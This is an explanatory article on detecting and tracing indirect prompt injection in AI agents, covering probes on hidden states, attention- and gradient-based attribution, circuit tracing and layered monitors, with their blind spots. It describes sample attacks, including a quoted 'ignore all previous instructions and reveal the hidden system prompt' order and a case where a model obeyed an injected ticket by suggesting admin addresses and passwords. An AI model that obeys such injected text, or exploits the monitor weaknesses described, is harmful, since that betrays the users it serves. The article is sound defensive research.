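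z = w·h + b  and  p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training sets w and b to reduce the average loss over N labeled turns:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here yᵢ is 1 for an exposed turn and 0 for any other. An exposed turn adds about 0.11 to the sum if the probe scores it at 0.9 and about 2.3 if the probe scores it at 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most.

The data come from AgentDojo. Four system prompts, four simulated applications and six ways of wording the attack give 92 usable combinations, because one attack does not apply to the office workspace. Dong and colleagues trained on eight combinations, drawn from the Slack and workspace applications, two attacks and two system prompts. Their strictest test uses the 16 combinations whose application, attack and system prompt were all absent from training, such as a banking run with a new attack and a new system prompt. For GLM-5.2,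 a 753-billion-parameter model, this split gave about 25,000 training turns and 23,000 test turns, roughly a quarter of them exposed.

On this test, the best probe for each of the eight models scored between 0.934 and 0.979. Model size made no obvious difference, since the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, reached 0.979 and the largest, Kimi-K3 with 2.8 trillion, reached 0.977. Probes that used random directions instead of trained weights averaged 0.46 to 0.59. The best layer was layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2, and a later layer in four other models. Dong and colleagues chose each model's layer by its score on the strict test, so the reported figures are somewhat optimistic for anyone who has to choose a layer in advance.

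The probes also need little training data and transfer to new settings. With 256 training examples, the probe for Qwen3-8B reached 0.909. With the full training set, it scored 0.965 on two other agent benchmarks and, after training only in English, 0.940 on a Chinese version of AgentDojo.

Dong and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B read other agents' transcripts, and the same probe detected exposure about as well as each agent's own probe did. This makes a closed model easier to monitor, because a small open model can read its transcripts. But if a second model can recover the signal from the transcript, the signal mostly reflects what the conversation contains, and is weak evidence of how the acting agent is responding to it.

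### What else differs between the examples

A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones. In this data, the negatives are the other turns of the same attacked runs, which differ from the exposed turns in other ways besides the injection.

Suppose the agent paying Alice has three turns. Before the first it has only the user's request, before the second it has just read the file with the line about Mallory, and before the third it has just received a short payment confirmation. Only the second turn is a positive example. The rule "flag the second turn" labels all three correctly without using the file's contents, and so does "flag any turn that follows a long tool result". Machine-learning researchers call such a rule a shortcut, meaning that it works on the test data for reasons unrelated to the property of interest.

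Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, raised this problem with a case study of one web agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model that reads screenshots. The attacks were banners laid over the page, and a linear probe distinguished attacked pages from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. The researchers then changed the banners' content, kept their position and size the same, and scored the new pages with the same probe.

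| Banner on the page | AUROC against clean pages | AUROC of the attack against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.998 | n/a |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Colored rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe reacted to a banner containing text but could not tell an attack from gibberish. The score of 0.718 is consistent with some sensitivity to meaning, but it is based on only 20 attacks and five different harmless instructions. The gibberish also kept the attack's characters and punctuation, so the probe could have been reacting to typography typical of attacks.

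For attacks written as text, probes trained in the same way scored only 0.705 when the injection was in the page's underlying text and 0.771 when it was in a tool result. A logistic regression on four numbers, with no access to the model, scored 1.000. One of the four was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version, which is always zero for clean examples. This made the test easy, but the score doesn't show that length would work as a detector, because a real monitor has no clean version to compare with.

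Dong and colleagues replied that this study used only 80 agent runs. They trained the Qwen3-8B probe on sets of increasing size and tracked the gap between its AUROC on the training data and on the strict test. With few examples, the training score rose quickly while the test score lagged, but the gap narrowed as they added more. They take the gap as a rough measure of how much a probe relies on shortcuts, and conclude that larger training sets reduce that reliance.

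This is a good answer for shortcuts that exist only in the training data, such as phrases peculiar to the Slack application, but it can't rule out shortcuts that also exist in the test data. The strict test changes the application, the attack and the system prompt, but it still takes its negatives from other turns of attacked AgentDojo runs. A probe that used the turn's position would therefore do well on both the training and test data and show no gap.

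### How far position and length go

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) measured how much such shortcuts can explain. They followed Dong and colleagues' recipe on six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, then trained a logistic regression on seven numbers, using no data from the models. Four of the numbers describe the position in the conversation: the step, the number of messages, the number of tool outputs, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the newest tool output, and all tool outputs combined.

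These seven numbers reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 when the test tasks came from the same applications as the training tasks, and 0.91 to 0.96 when the test tasks came from applications absent from the training data. The probes on hidden states scored 0.97 to 1.00, and position alone scored 0.80 to 0.86.

These results don't prove that the probes use position and length, only that a probe could pass the test that way. To find out what the probes respond to, Kale and Vishwanath held the moment fixed and varied the text. One of their examples is a banking task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill from a file. The file contains a formatted block, signed with the user's name, that asks for a transfer to the attacker's account. They prepared four variants of this moment:

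- The clean twin is the same moment in a run of the same task without an injection.
- The look-alike keeps the formatted block and the signature, but the message is a harmless notice that a planning review has moved to Friday.
- The harmless instruction replaces the block with a plain sentence for a human reader, like the one about the laptop.
- The plain-text attack keeps the request for a transfer and drops the formatting.

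A good probe would flag the real attack and the plain-text one, but not the other three. At the default threshold, a probability of 0.5, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes in applications they had trained on. They still detected something about the injection, because they ranked the real attack above its clean twin with a median AUROC of 0.87. The same probes had scored about 0.99 on the standard test, so that test did not reveal the weakness.

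### Matched negatives

The remedy is to add such cases to the training data. For each attack with the formatted block, Kale and Vishwanath added its clean counterpart and a look-alike, both labeled negative. These are matched negatives, examples that match an attack in everything the probe should ignore. They also added the remaining turns of the clean runs as negatives and plain-text attacks as positives, so that formatting alone would not predict the label either.

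It is easy to see from the probe's formula why this works. If h₁ is the hidden state for an attack and h₀ the state for its clean twin, the two scores differ by:

z₁ − z₀ = w·(h₁ − h₀)

Both states come from the same point in the conversation, so the probe can't use position, or anything else they share, to tell them apart. A clean twin has a shorter tool output than the attack, so the probe could still use length. The look-alike removes much of that cue because its block is similar in length to the attack's.

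The table gives the median share of each kind of case that the probes flagged at the default threshold.

| Case | Standard, familiar applications | Matched, familiar applications | Standard, new applications | Matched, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

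In familiar applications, false alarms fell sharply while detection of plain-text attacks barely changed. Because Kale and Vishwanath had also changed how they fit the linear classifier, they trained a control using the new method on the old data. It still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes, so most of the improvement came from the new data.

Clean twins and look-alikes each mainly reduce false alarms on their own kind of input. In a separate comparison, adding only clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but the probes still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the probes still flagged 37% of twins. Clean data from other points in the conversation helped much less than twins did. Teams collecting training data for a monitor therefore need clean runs of the same tasks they attack, not just more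 ordinary traffic.

The repair is narrower than the table suggests, because all the training look-alikes used one template. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack formats, the new probes flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. AgentDojo also reuses one attacker account in each application, so a probe could learn to react to that account number.

In new applications, false alarms stayed low but detection became unreliable. The probes caught only 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold, partly because their scores were lower overall in these applications. Giving each probe its own threshold, set to flag 5% of clean twins, makes the comparison fairer. At these thresholds, the matched probe caught 82% of attacks on Gemma-4, compared with 30% for the standard probe, and 96% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 78%. Both probes caught 91% on gpt-oss-20b. The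 matched probe was slightly worse on both Nemotron models, and neither probe caught a third of attacks on Qwen3.5-9B. Training on three applications rather than two did not help.

Reading hidden states may not be necessary for this task. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple text classifier on the words and word pairs in the latest tool output, using the same matched data. In familiar applications, it flagged 8% of clean twins and 4% of look-alikes, fewer than the probe, but it also caught fewer plain-text attacks (85% against 96%). Its threshold did not carry over to new applications, where the classifier caught 38% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, while the probe caught 82%. With a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, the classifier caught 87% and the probe 74%. The case for the probe is therefore mostly practical. It adds little computation, because the agent's model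 has to process the text anyway, and its threshold transfers better.

### Probes as a first filter

A probe with these error rates shouldn't block anything by itself. In a layered defense, it screens every tool output and passes only those it flags to a slower check, such as a second language model that reads the conversation. Kale and Vishwanath cite deployments that target other risks, where putting a probe in front of a larger classifier cut costs more than tenfold.

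The saving depends on the false-positive rate, because harmless tool outputs vastly outnumber attacks. If a share a of N tool outputs contains an attack, and the probe flags a share d of attacks and a share f of harmless outputs, the number of second checks is:

checks = N × [a × d + (1 − a) × f]

If 1% of a million tool outputs contain an attack, there are 10,000 attacks and 990,000 harmless outputs. A probe that catches 95% of the attacks and flags 1% of the harmless outputs sends 9,500 attacks and 9,900 false alarms to the second check, so slightly more than half of its alarms are false. At one second each, the 19,400 checks take about five and a half hours of computation.

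Now raise the false-positive rate to 31% and let the probe catch every attack. The number of checks rises to about 317,000, and only one alarm in 32 is real. This is close to what Kale and Vishwanath measured for the standard probes at the default threshold in familiar applications, where the median was 315,000 checks per million outputs, or 88 hours. The probes with matched negatives needed 74,000, or 21 hours. (The standard probes flagged a far larger share of clean twins, 80%, because twins sit at exactly the moments where attacks usually arrive, and most ordinary tool outputs do not.)

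One attack in a hundred outputs is also a high rate. Kale and Vishwanath note that it is close to an estimate for résumés but above the estimates for web pages. If one output in 10,000 contained an attack, the probe with 95% detection and 1% false alarms would catch 95 attacks in a million outputs and raise about 10,000 false alarms, more than 100 for each attack caught.

A stricter threshold reduces the number of checks, but it also shrinks the advantage of matched negatives. Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold so that each probe flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the applications it had trained on. In those applications, the standard and matched probes both needed about 20,000 checks per million. The matched probes flagged 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent and the standard probes 79%, but the new classifier reached 91% even when trained on the old data. In new applications,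 with the threshold set on each application's own traffic, the standard probes flagged 87% and the matched probes 74%. Most clean twins score below such a strict threshold, so the shortcut does little harm there. Matched negatives matter more where harmless text resembles an attack. At the threshold from the training applications, the matched probes flagged 2% of look-alikes in familiar applications and the standard probes 22%.

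These estimates optimistically assume that the second check catches every attack it receives. Adding a second check usually reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through, as it did in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which checks the agent's actions in two stages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that a fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and that a slower second stage, which reasons about the flagged calls, reduced this to 0.4%. The second stage also cleared some simulated data thefts that the first had caught, which raised the share that got through from 1.8% to 5.7%.

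### Anthropic's probes in use

Claude Code also has an input-side probe that scans file contents, web pages and other tool outputs before they reach the agent. When the probe flags an output, it adds a warning telling the agent to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request. No second model is called to check the text, so a false alarm doesn't trigger an extra check, although it could make the agent distrust a file it needs.

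According to the system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic was running such probes across many of its products by July 2026. The company says they inspect tool results and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. It is unclear from this description whether the probes read the agent's own hidden states, though Kale and Vishwanath cite them as an example of the technique.

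The system card compares attack success with and without the probes. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. For Claude Opus 4.8 without extended thinking, the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 17.44% to 4.11%. For Opus 5 with extended thinking, they cut it from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success fell from 13 to 4. For Claude Mythos 5, the rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%.

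The probes helped less when the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface. They reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 with extended thinking from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once rose from 7 to 8 out of 14. When an attacker has 200 tries at each scenario, blocking about a quarter of the successful attempts can still leave at least one success in just as many scenarios. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate with these figures, so readers can't tell how much harmless content the probes also flagged.

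## Can attention, gradients or circuits show which passage an action came from?

A probe that flags a tool result doesn't show what the agent did with it. If an agent has read twenty files and paid Mallory, an investigator may want to know which file was responsible. *TracLLM* (2025) calls this task context traceback: finding the passages in a long context that contributed most to a given output. Attention weights do this well for planted instructions, at least in question-answering tests. Gradients have done badly in long contexts, and an attempt to trace injected commands through the circuits of a small model could follow them only part of the way. All of these methods produce scores, but showing that the highest-scoring passage caused the action requires an intervention.

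### Attention Tracker

Each layer divides its attention among several heads, which work in parallel, and each head's weights for a token add up to 1. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, looked at the last token of the input, because its hidden state determines the first token of the reply. For head h in layer l, they added up the weights α that this last token gives to the tokens of the instruction I:

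Attn(l, h) = Σ αᵢ, over all tokens i in I

Certain attention heads put much of their weight on the instruction when the data was clean, but that weight moved to the injected command when the data contained an injection. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect.

Only some heads show it, so the method begins by selecting them. Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences to serve as clean data, with an instruction to say a random word. They made an attacked copy of each sentence by adding a command to ignore the instruction and say something else. A head qualifies if:

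(μ_clean − kσ_clean) − (μ_attack + kσ_attack) > 0

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's attention to the instruction, and k is 4. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head's attention to the instruction averages 0.60 on clean data and 0.20 under attack, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05. The left side is 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08, so the head qualifies. If the second standard deviation were 0.08, the result would be −0.04 and the head would not qualify. In Llama 3 8B the rule keeps about 0.3% of the heads, or roughly three out of 1,024. Using only those heads gave an AUROC of 0.986 on one dataset, compared with 0.821 for all heads together.

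The focus score is the average of Attn(l, h) over the selected heads, and a low score signals an attack. The public code instead divides the attention on the instruction by the attention on the instruction and the data combined, as Kawasaki and Lee (2026) point out in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*. If a head puts 0.30 of its weight on the instruction, 0.10 on the data and the rest on formatting tokens, the published formula gives 0.30 and the code gives 0.75.

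Attention Tracker reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on two sets of short, single-turn prompts, tested on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Kawasaki and Lee ran it on the same models with 51 examples from AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, and the average AUROC fell to 0.57. In the smallest model, 41.7% of the heads gave the user's request a larger share of their attention when an injection was present. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all of these heads because it keeps only heads whose attention shifts away from the instruction.

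Kawasaki and Lee therefore kept every head and gave each one a weight, which could be positive or negative:

w = (μ_attack − μ_clean) / (σ²_attack + σ²_clean)

They also add a small constant to keep the denominator away from zero. This version scored 0.94 on held-out AgentDojo examples when trained on other AgentDojo examples, but only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo when trained on other data. Attention Tracker, given the same AgentDojo training, scored 0.62. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few examples, but they give little support to the original claim that heads chosen on random sentences work everywhere.

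Even where Attention Tracker works, it can't identify the responsible file because it measures only how much attention stays on the instruction, not where the rest goes.

### Scoring each passage with AttnTrace

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) uses attention to rank passages after the model has produced its output. It splits the context into 100-word passages, appends the model's output, and runs the model over the whole sequence. It then averages the attention each context token receives from the output tokens across all heads and layers.

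Simply averaging these values within a passage works poorly, for two reasons. Most of the attention lands on a few tokens, such as periods, and the rest is mostly noise. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five tokens with the most attention in each passage. Attention also spreads out when several passages call for the same output, so each of them looks less important than it is. To counter this, AttnTrace draws 30 random subsets, each with 40% of the passages, and scores every passage within the subsets that include it. The final score for passage t is:

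score(t) = (1/B) Σ_b e_b(t)

B is the number of subsets, and e_b(t) is the passage's top-five average in subset b, or zero if the passage isn't in that subset. If the line about Mallory is in two files, some subsets will contain only one of them, and that file gets the attention the two would otherwise share.

In one test, Wang and colleagues inserted the same malicious instruction five times into contexts averaging about 11,000 words, and used each method to select five passages. Precision is the share of the selected passages that contained injected text.

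| Method | What it measures for each passage | Precision | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the output's probability to the passage | 0.06 | 8.8 |
| Leave-one-out | Fall in the output's probability without the passage | 0.17 | 192.1 |
| Plain attention | Average attention over all its tokens | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Single passage | Probability of the output given that passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 |
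| TracLLM | Effect on the output's probability, found by a search over groups | 0.94 | 403.7 |
| AttnTrace | Top-five attention, averaged over subsets | 0.99 | 21.7 |

Leave-one-out does badly here because four copies remain after it deletes one. The single-passage test is a better alternative to AttnTrace. It needs no access to the model's internals, runs five times faster and is nearly as precise, though it should fail when two passages work only in combination. The task was also easy, because each planted instruction contained the wrong answer word for word, so a plain text search for that answer would probably have found it.

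Intervention provides some evidence too. Across six kinds of attack, deleting the five passages that AttnTrace selected cut the attack success rate from 57–86% to 1–3%, so those passages included text that the attacks depended on.

AttnTrace can also help a detector that performs poorly on long inputs. On such inputs, Attention Tracker missed 64% of basic attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean samples. With only AttnTrace's top three passages as input, it missed 21% and raised false alarms on 6%. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents Rennervate, a system trained on attention features to locate individual injected tokens, so that software can delete them and keep the rest of the document.

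### What an attention weight leaves out

An attention head doesn't copy a token's weight into the output. It adds up value vectors v, which it computes from the hidden states of the tokens it attends to:

head output = Σ αᵢvᵢ

An attention weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2. The token with less attention therefore contributes four times as much. Hidden states also mix information from different tokens. By the middle of the model, the hidden state of a period in the second file may contain information from the first file, so attention to the second file could bring in the first file's line about Mallory. Attention weights show where information could have flowed, but not what information arrived or whether it affected the action.

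Wang and colleagues had no access to GPT-5's attention, so to test AttnTrace on its outputs they gave them to Llama 3.1 8B and used Llama's attention instead. Precision was 0.68, almost the same as the 0.69 for Llama's own outputs in the same setting. The score therefore mostly reflects the text, as with the exposure probe that worked on other agents' transcripts, and is weak evidence about the computation that produced the output.

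Hung and colleagues support their causal interpretation with a positive correlation between how often a kind of attack succeeds and how much attention it draws away from the instruction. To confirm that interpretation, an experimenter would set the attention weights on the injected line's tokens to zero in the selected heads and check whether the payment goes back to Alice. Doing the same to a harmless passage that receives as much attention should leave the action unchanged.

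### Gradients as an estimate of a passage's effect

Let f(x) be the log-probability of paying Mallory, where x is the list of token embeddings. To estimate what would happen if neutral embeddings x′ replaced those of a passage P, multiply each change by the gradient, meaning the sensitivity of f to that embedding, and add up the results:

f(x) − f(x′) ≈ Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, over all tokens i in P

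This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the model as linear near the current input. Some methods drop the first factor and use only the size of the gradient. For example, *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (2025) ranks tokens by the sum of the gradient's absolute values. One backward pass gives the gradients for every token, so this takes less compute than deleting passages one by one.

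The first-order estimate can be badly wrong when the model is already certain. In an invented model, the probability of paying Mallory is 1/(1 + e⁴⁻ˢ), where s is the strength of the hidden line. At s = 12 the probability is 0.9997 and the slope is only about 0.0003, so the first-order estimate is that removing the line would lower the probability by 0.004. Setting s to 0 actually lowers it by 0.98.

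Integrated gradients address this by averaging the gradient along a path from x′ to x, which recovers the full 0.98 in the invented model. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to choose how to steer a model, found them more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input. However, integrated gradients need many more passes, and the points along the path are blends of embeddings that match no real text.

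The choice of output token also matters. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026), which searches for injected commands in images, proves that the gradient of the first output token can fail when the clean and attacked outputs begin alike. The payment example has this problem because the calls that pay Alice and Mallory both begin with the name of the payment function. A gradient taken there mostly reflects the user's request, so an investigator would have to take it at the recipient's name.

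In AttnTrace's comparison, gradients had a precision of only 0.05 to 0.08 on three datasets, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noise in long contexts. One can check a gradient score by replacing the passage and comparing the actual change in probability with the estimate. If the two disagree, the actual change is more reliable.

### Gradients of the weights in InstructDetector

InstructDetector, from *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses gradients to detect instructions in outside documents. It gives Llama 3.1 8B a document on its own, paired with the reply "Sure", a common way to answer an instruction, and computes how the model's attention parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. These gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, so they don't score any passage.

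The detector takes the gradients from layer 14 of 32 and shrinks them to 400,000 numbers by keeping only the largest value in each group. It projects these down to 4,096 numbers, the size of a hidden state, and joins them to the last token's hidden state from the same layer. A small neural network, trained on 200 documents, classifies the result. It correctly classified 99.6% of documents like those in training, and 96.9% when both the documents and the inserted instructions came from new sources.

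Combining hidden states with gradients adds little, since on the new sources hidden states alone reached 96.2% and gradients alone 96.25%. Replacing "Sure" with "I'm sorry" still gave 95.15%, so the signal doesn't depend much on the reply expressing agreement. InstructDetector judges a whole document before the agent acts, without seeing the user's request, so it detects whether an injection is present but can't show what influenced a later action.

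### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is meant to show the steps between input and output, which attention and gradients leave out. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) starts with the MLP, the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. The MLP's individual units tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a substitute made of features, only a few of which are active at any token. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as being inside an acronym. The model with these substitutes in place is called the replacement model.

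For one prompt and one output token, the graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. Error nodes stand for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight:

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the source's activity, and w is the strength of the connection. A feature with activity 2.0 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1.0 to its target. The contributions entering a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can start at the output and follow the largest ones back to particular words in the prompt. Full graphs can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behavior.

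The graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. For a single prompt, the error nodes make the outputs match exactly, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that the mechanisms may still differ.

The method also holds the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. A graph can therefore show that information moved from the line about Mallory to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to that line. If Hung and colleagues are right that injections work by drawing attention away from the user's instruction, the graph does not explain that shift in attention, which is the most important step.

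### An injected email task in Qwen3-1.7B

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let outsiders build attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. In November 2025, Zenity Labs' *0-click indirect prompt injection with tool use* applied them to Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. In the 486-token prompt, a search of the user's notes returned a command that involved sending an email. The injection partly succeeded, since the model called an Amazon tool but never sent the email.

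Zenity Labs worked back from the marker that opens a tool call and found a chain through three positions: the end of the prompt, the word "email", and the marker of the earlier, legitimate tool call. Changing some features at the end of the prompt made the model ask the user whether to carry out the malicious instructions. But the feature with the largest contribution had no recognizable meaning.

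Seven features at the earlier marker suggested that the model was repeating a pattern, making a second tool call because it had already made one. That can't be the whole explanation, because all 544 prompts in the dataset had the same structure, yet many of the injections failed.

The graph had few features around the injection. Two looked related to email, although one responded to the word "egg". Scaling them by +4 lowered the probability of a tool call from 76.2% to 38.1%, and scaling them by −3 lowered it to 45.7%. If these features promoted the call, strengthening and reversing them should have had opposite effects. Since both edits lowered the probability, they may have disrupted the model, and stronger edits did make its output unintelligible.

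Zenity Labs concluded that the earlier tool call mattered more than the injected text. The graph supports this only for the decision whether to call a tool, because it explains a single output token and the model chooses the tool and its arguments in the tokens that follow.

A second trace got further but was also incomplete. The page held a scone recipe and a command to deposit money, and the model followed the command. When the researchers added a "title" field to the tool result, the model stopped doing so and began its reply with "I". They found a feature that promotes this word, and reversing it restored the tool call. But the inputs to that feature were mostly error nodes, so the graph didn't link the feature to the title.

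To confirm a graph, researchers must change a feature in the original model and check that the later features and the action change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues did this on their own examples and found that the results mostly matched the graphs, with some deviations. For an injection, researchers would have to change features at the injected text's token positions. Activation patching, which Yu and colleagues used to change a model's choice of tool, can test the link between the injected text and the action without a replacement model.

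### The decisive step and the decisive sentence

An agent's history also has an order, which methods built for a pile of documents ignore. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, first look for the step that made the action likely, then for the sentence within it. They replay the history one component at a time, where a component is a user message, a tool result or something the agent wrote. After each one they compute the log-probability of the action a that the agent eventually took. The gain from component i is:

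gᵢ = log p(a | C₁…Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁…Cᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the log-probability of paying Mallory is −12 after the user's request, −11.5 after the agent decides to open the file, and −0.5 once the file's contents arrive. The file's gain is 11, so the search moves to its sentences. Each sentence s gets two scores:

Drop(s) = log p(a | full context) − log p(a | context without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | full context)

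Drop measures whether the sentence is necessary for the action, and Hold measures whether it is sufficient. The method ranks sentences by the sum of the two scores. The full-context term cancels in that sum, leaving log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | context without s). If the file contains the line about Mallory twice, Drop is zero for both copies, but the sum still ranks them above ordinary sentences because each copy makes the payment far more likely on its own than an ordinary sentence would.

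Both stages use only the probabilities that the model reports for a given text, so they don't need hidden states, attention weights or gradients. The sentence stage can also use other attribution methods, including ones that rely on internals. Qian and colleagues tried gradients there, but the computation ran out of memory on long histories.

They tested the method on eight histories from Llama 3.1 70B. In one, the user asks the agent to read an email about a project, and an injection in the email gets the agent to send the user's address data to an outsider. The method picked the tool result containing the email as the decisive step and the injected command as the decisive sentence. Over all cases, its top sentence was correct 94% of the time, compared with 81% for leave-one-out. A sentence counted as correct if all five human annotators had marked it as a likely contributor, so the test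 measures agreement with human judgment more than cause.

Because the method replays the steps in order, that order also affects their scores. If the user's request and the hidden line are both necessary, most of the gain is assigned to whichever comes later. If two files contain the same line, most of it is assigned to the file the agent read first. The agent's own text can also score highly. In a delivery example, the user reported a rainstorm and the agent moved a package to the garage, but the step with the highest score was the one in which the agent updated its memory with the weather. Similarly, if an agent writes down a plan to pay Mallory before doing so, the plan could score higher than the file that led to it. The investigator would then have to run the method again with the plan as the action to explain.

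## Do internal signals separate an injection that is obeyed from one that is ignored?

Most of the detectors covered so far were trained to tell injected text from clean text. This can make them poor at detecting the injections that work, because the features that make an injection easy to notice can also make it easy for the model to refuse. Gupta and Tembey give two examples from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. In one, meeting notes end with an order to ignore all previous instructions and reveal the hidden system prompt. The model refused and offered to summarize the meeting. In the other, a support ticket about travel expenses contains an "internal note" with a request for administrator web addresses instead of a summary. The model complied and suggested likely addresses, account names and passwords. A detector of attack-like text would probably score the meeting notes higher than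 the support ticket, even though only the injection in the ticket worked.

### Five signals on the same attacks

Gupta and Tembey compared five internal signals on this Qwen model and on Gemma-4-26B. Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs. Every input had a trusted task, such as summarizing a document, followed by a field of external content. A judging model read each response twice and decided whether it materially carried out the attacker's request, and another pass settled disagreements and doubtful cases. Quoting the injection or warning about it did not count. Qwen obeyed 800 of the attacks and Gemma obeyed 569. None of the detectors was trained on these outcomes.

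The signals were Attention Tracker, PIShield, the exposure probe, a role probe, and a detector built on the Jacobian lens, a new way to read hidden states as words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed the lens at Anthropic. It starts from a question about sensitivity: if the hidden state h at layer l changed slightly, how would the final-layer states at that position and later ones change? A matrix called the Jacobian holds the answer. Averaging it over 1,000 ordinary prompts gives one matrix J for each layer, and the lens then scores every token in the vocabulary:

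token scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into token scores, norm is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top-ranked tokens are the words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later. The Jacobian is averaged across prompts because a single prompt's Jacobian would also reflect how the model uses the concept in that prompt. In one example, the lens showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally flagging suspicious search results as a prompt injection. The lens can only find concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

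Gupta and Tembey tracked how highly the lens ranked words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud" and trained a logistic regression on these readings to separate clean inputs from injected ones. Some of the readings come from the first 20 tokens of the response, so the detector can't block a response before it starts.

The table gives each signal's AUROC for obeyed and ignored attacks, both measured against the same harmless inputs.

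| Signal | What it reads | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, ignored | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Shift of attention from the task to the external content | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | Hidden state just before the reply | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | Resemblance of the external content to system text | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
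| Jacobian lens | Attack-related words in the hidden states | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | Hidden state of the last input token | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield and the lens detect ignored attacks better than obeyed ones in both models, and the other three do better on obeyed ones. A single score for all attacks would hide this difference. On Qwen, Attention Tracker and PIShield have almost the same overall AUROC (0.794 and 0.793), even though Attention Tracker does better on obeyed attacks and PIShield on ignored ones.

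Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield and the lens capture the model's recognition of an injection, which helps it refuse, while the other signals are closer to capturing the injected text's influence on the response. The second claim is plausible for Attention Tracker, since a model has to draw on the injected text to follow it. It is less clear for the exposure probe, which was trained only to detect whether an injection had just arrived.

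The table also doesn't compare obeyed attacks with ignored ones directly, but the average scores do, and they show the same pattern. On Qwen, Attention Tracker averaged 0.808 for obeyed attacks and 0.475 for ignored ones, while PIShield averaged 0.594 for obeyed attacks and 0.856 for ignored ones. But averages don't show how often a detector would rank an obeyed attack above an ignored one.

A bigger problem is that the obeyed and ignored attacks are different texts, so a signal could separate them by wording, length or type of attack. Gupta and Tembey added to these differences by replacing some failed attacks with versions that worked, which they made by appending a directive to treat the embedded instruction as authoritative. These versions make up 234 of the 569 attacks that Gemma obeyed (41%), but only 53 of the 800 that Qwen obeyed (7%). A detector that reacts to the added directive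 would therefore do better on obeyed attacks than on ignored ones, mainly on Gemma. This can't explain much of Attention Tracker's advantage on obeyed attacks, because that advantage is about 0.25 on both models. It might explain why the exposure probe's advantage is 0.24 on Gemma and only 0.06 on Qwen.

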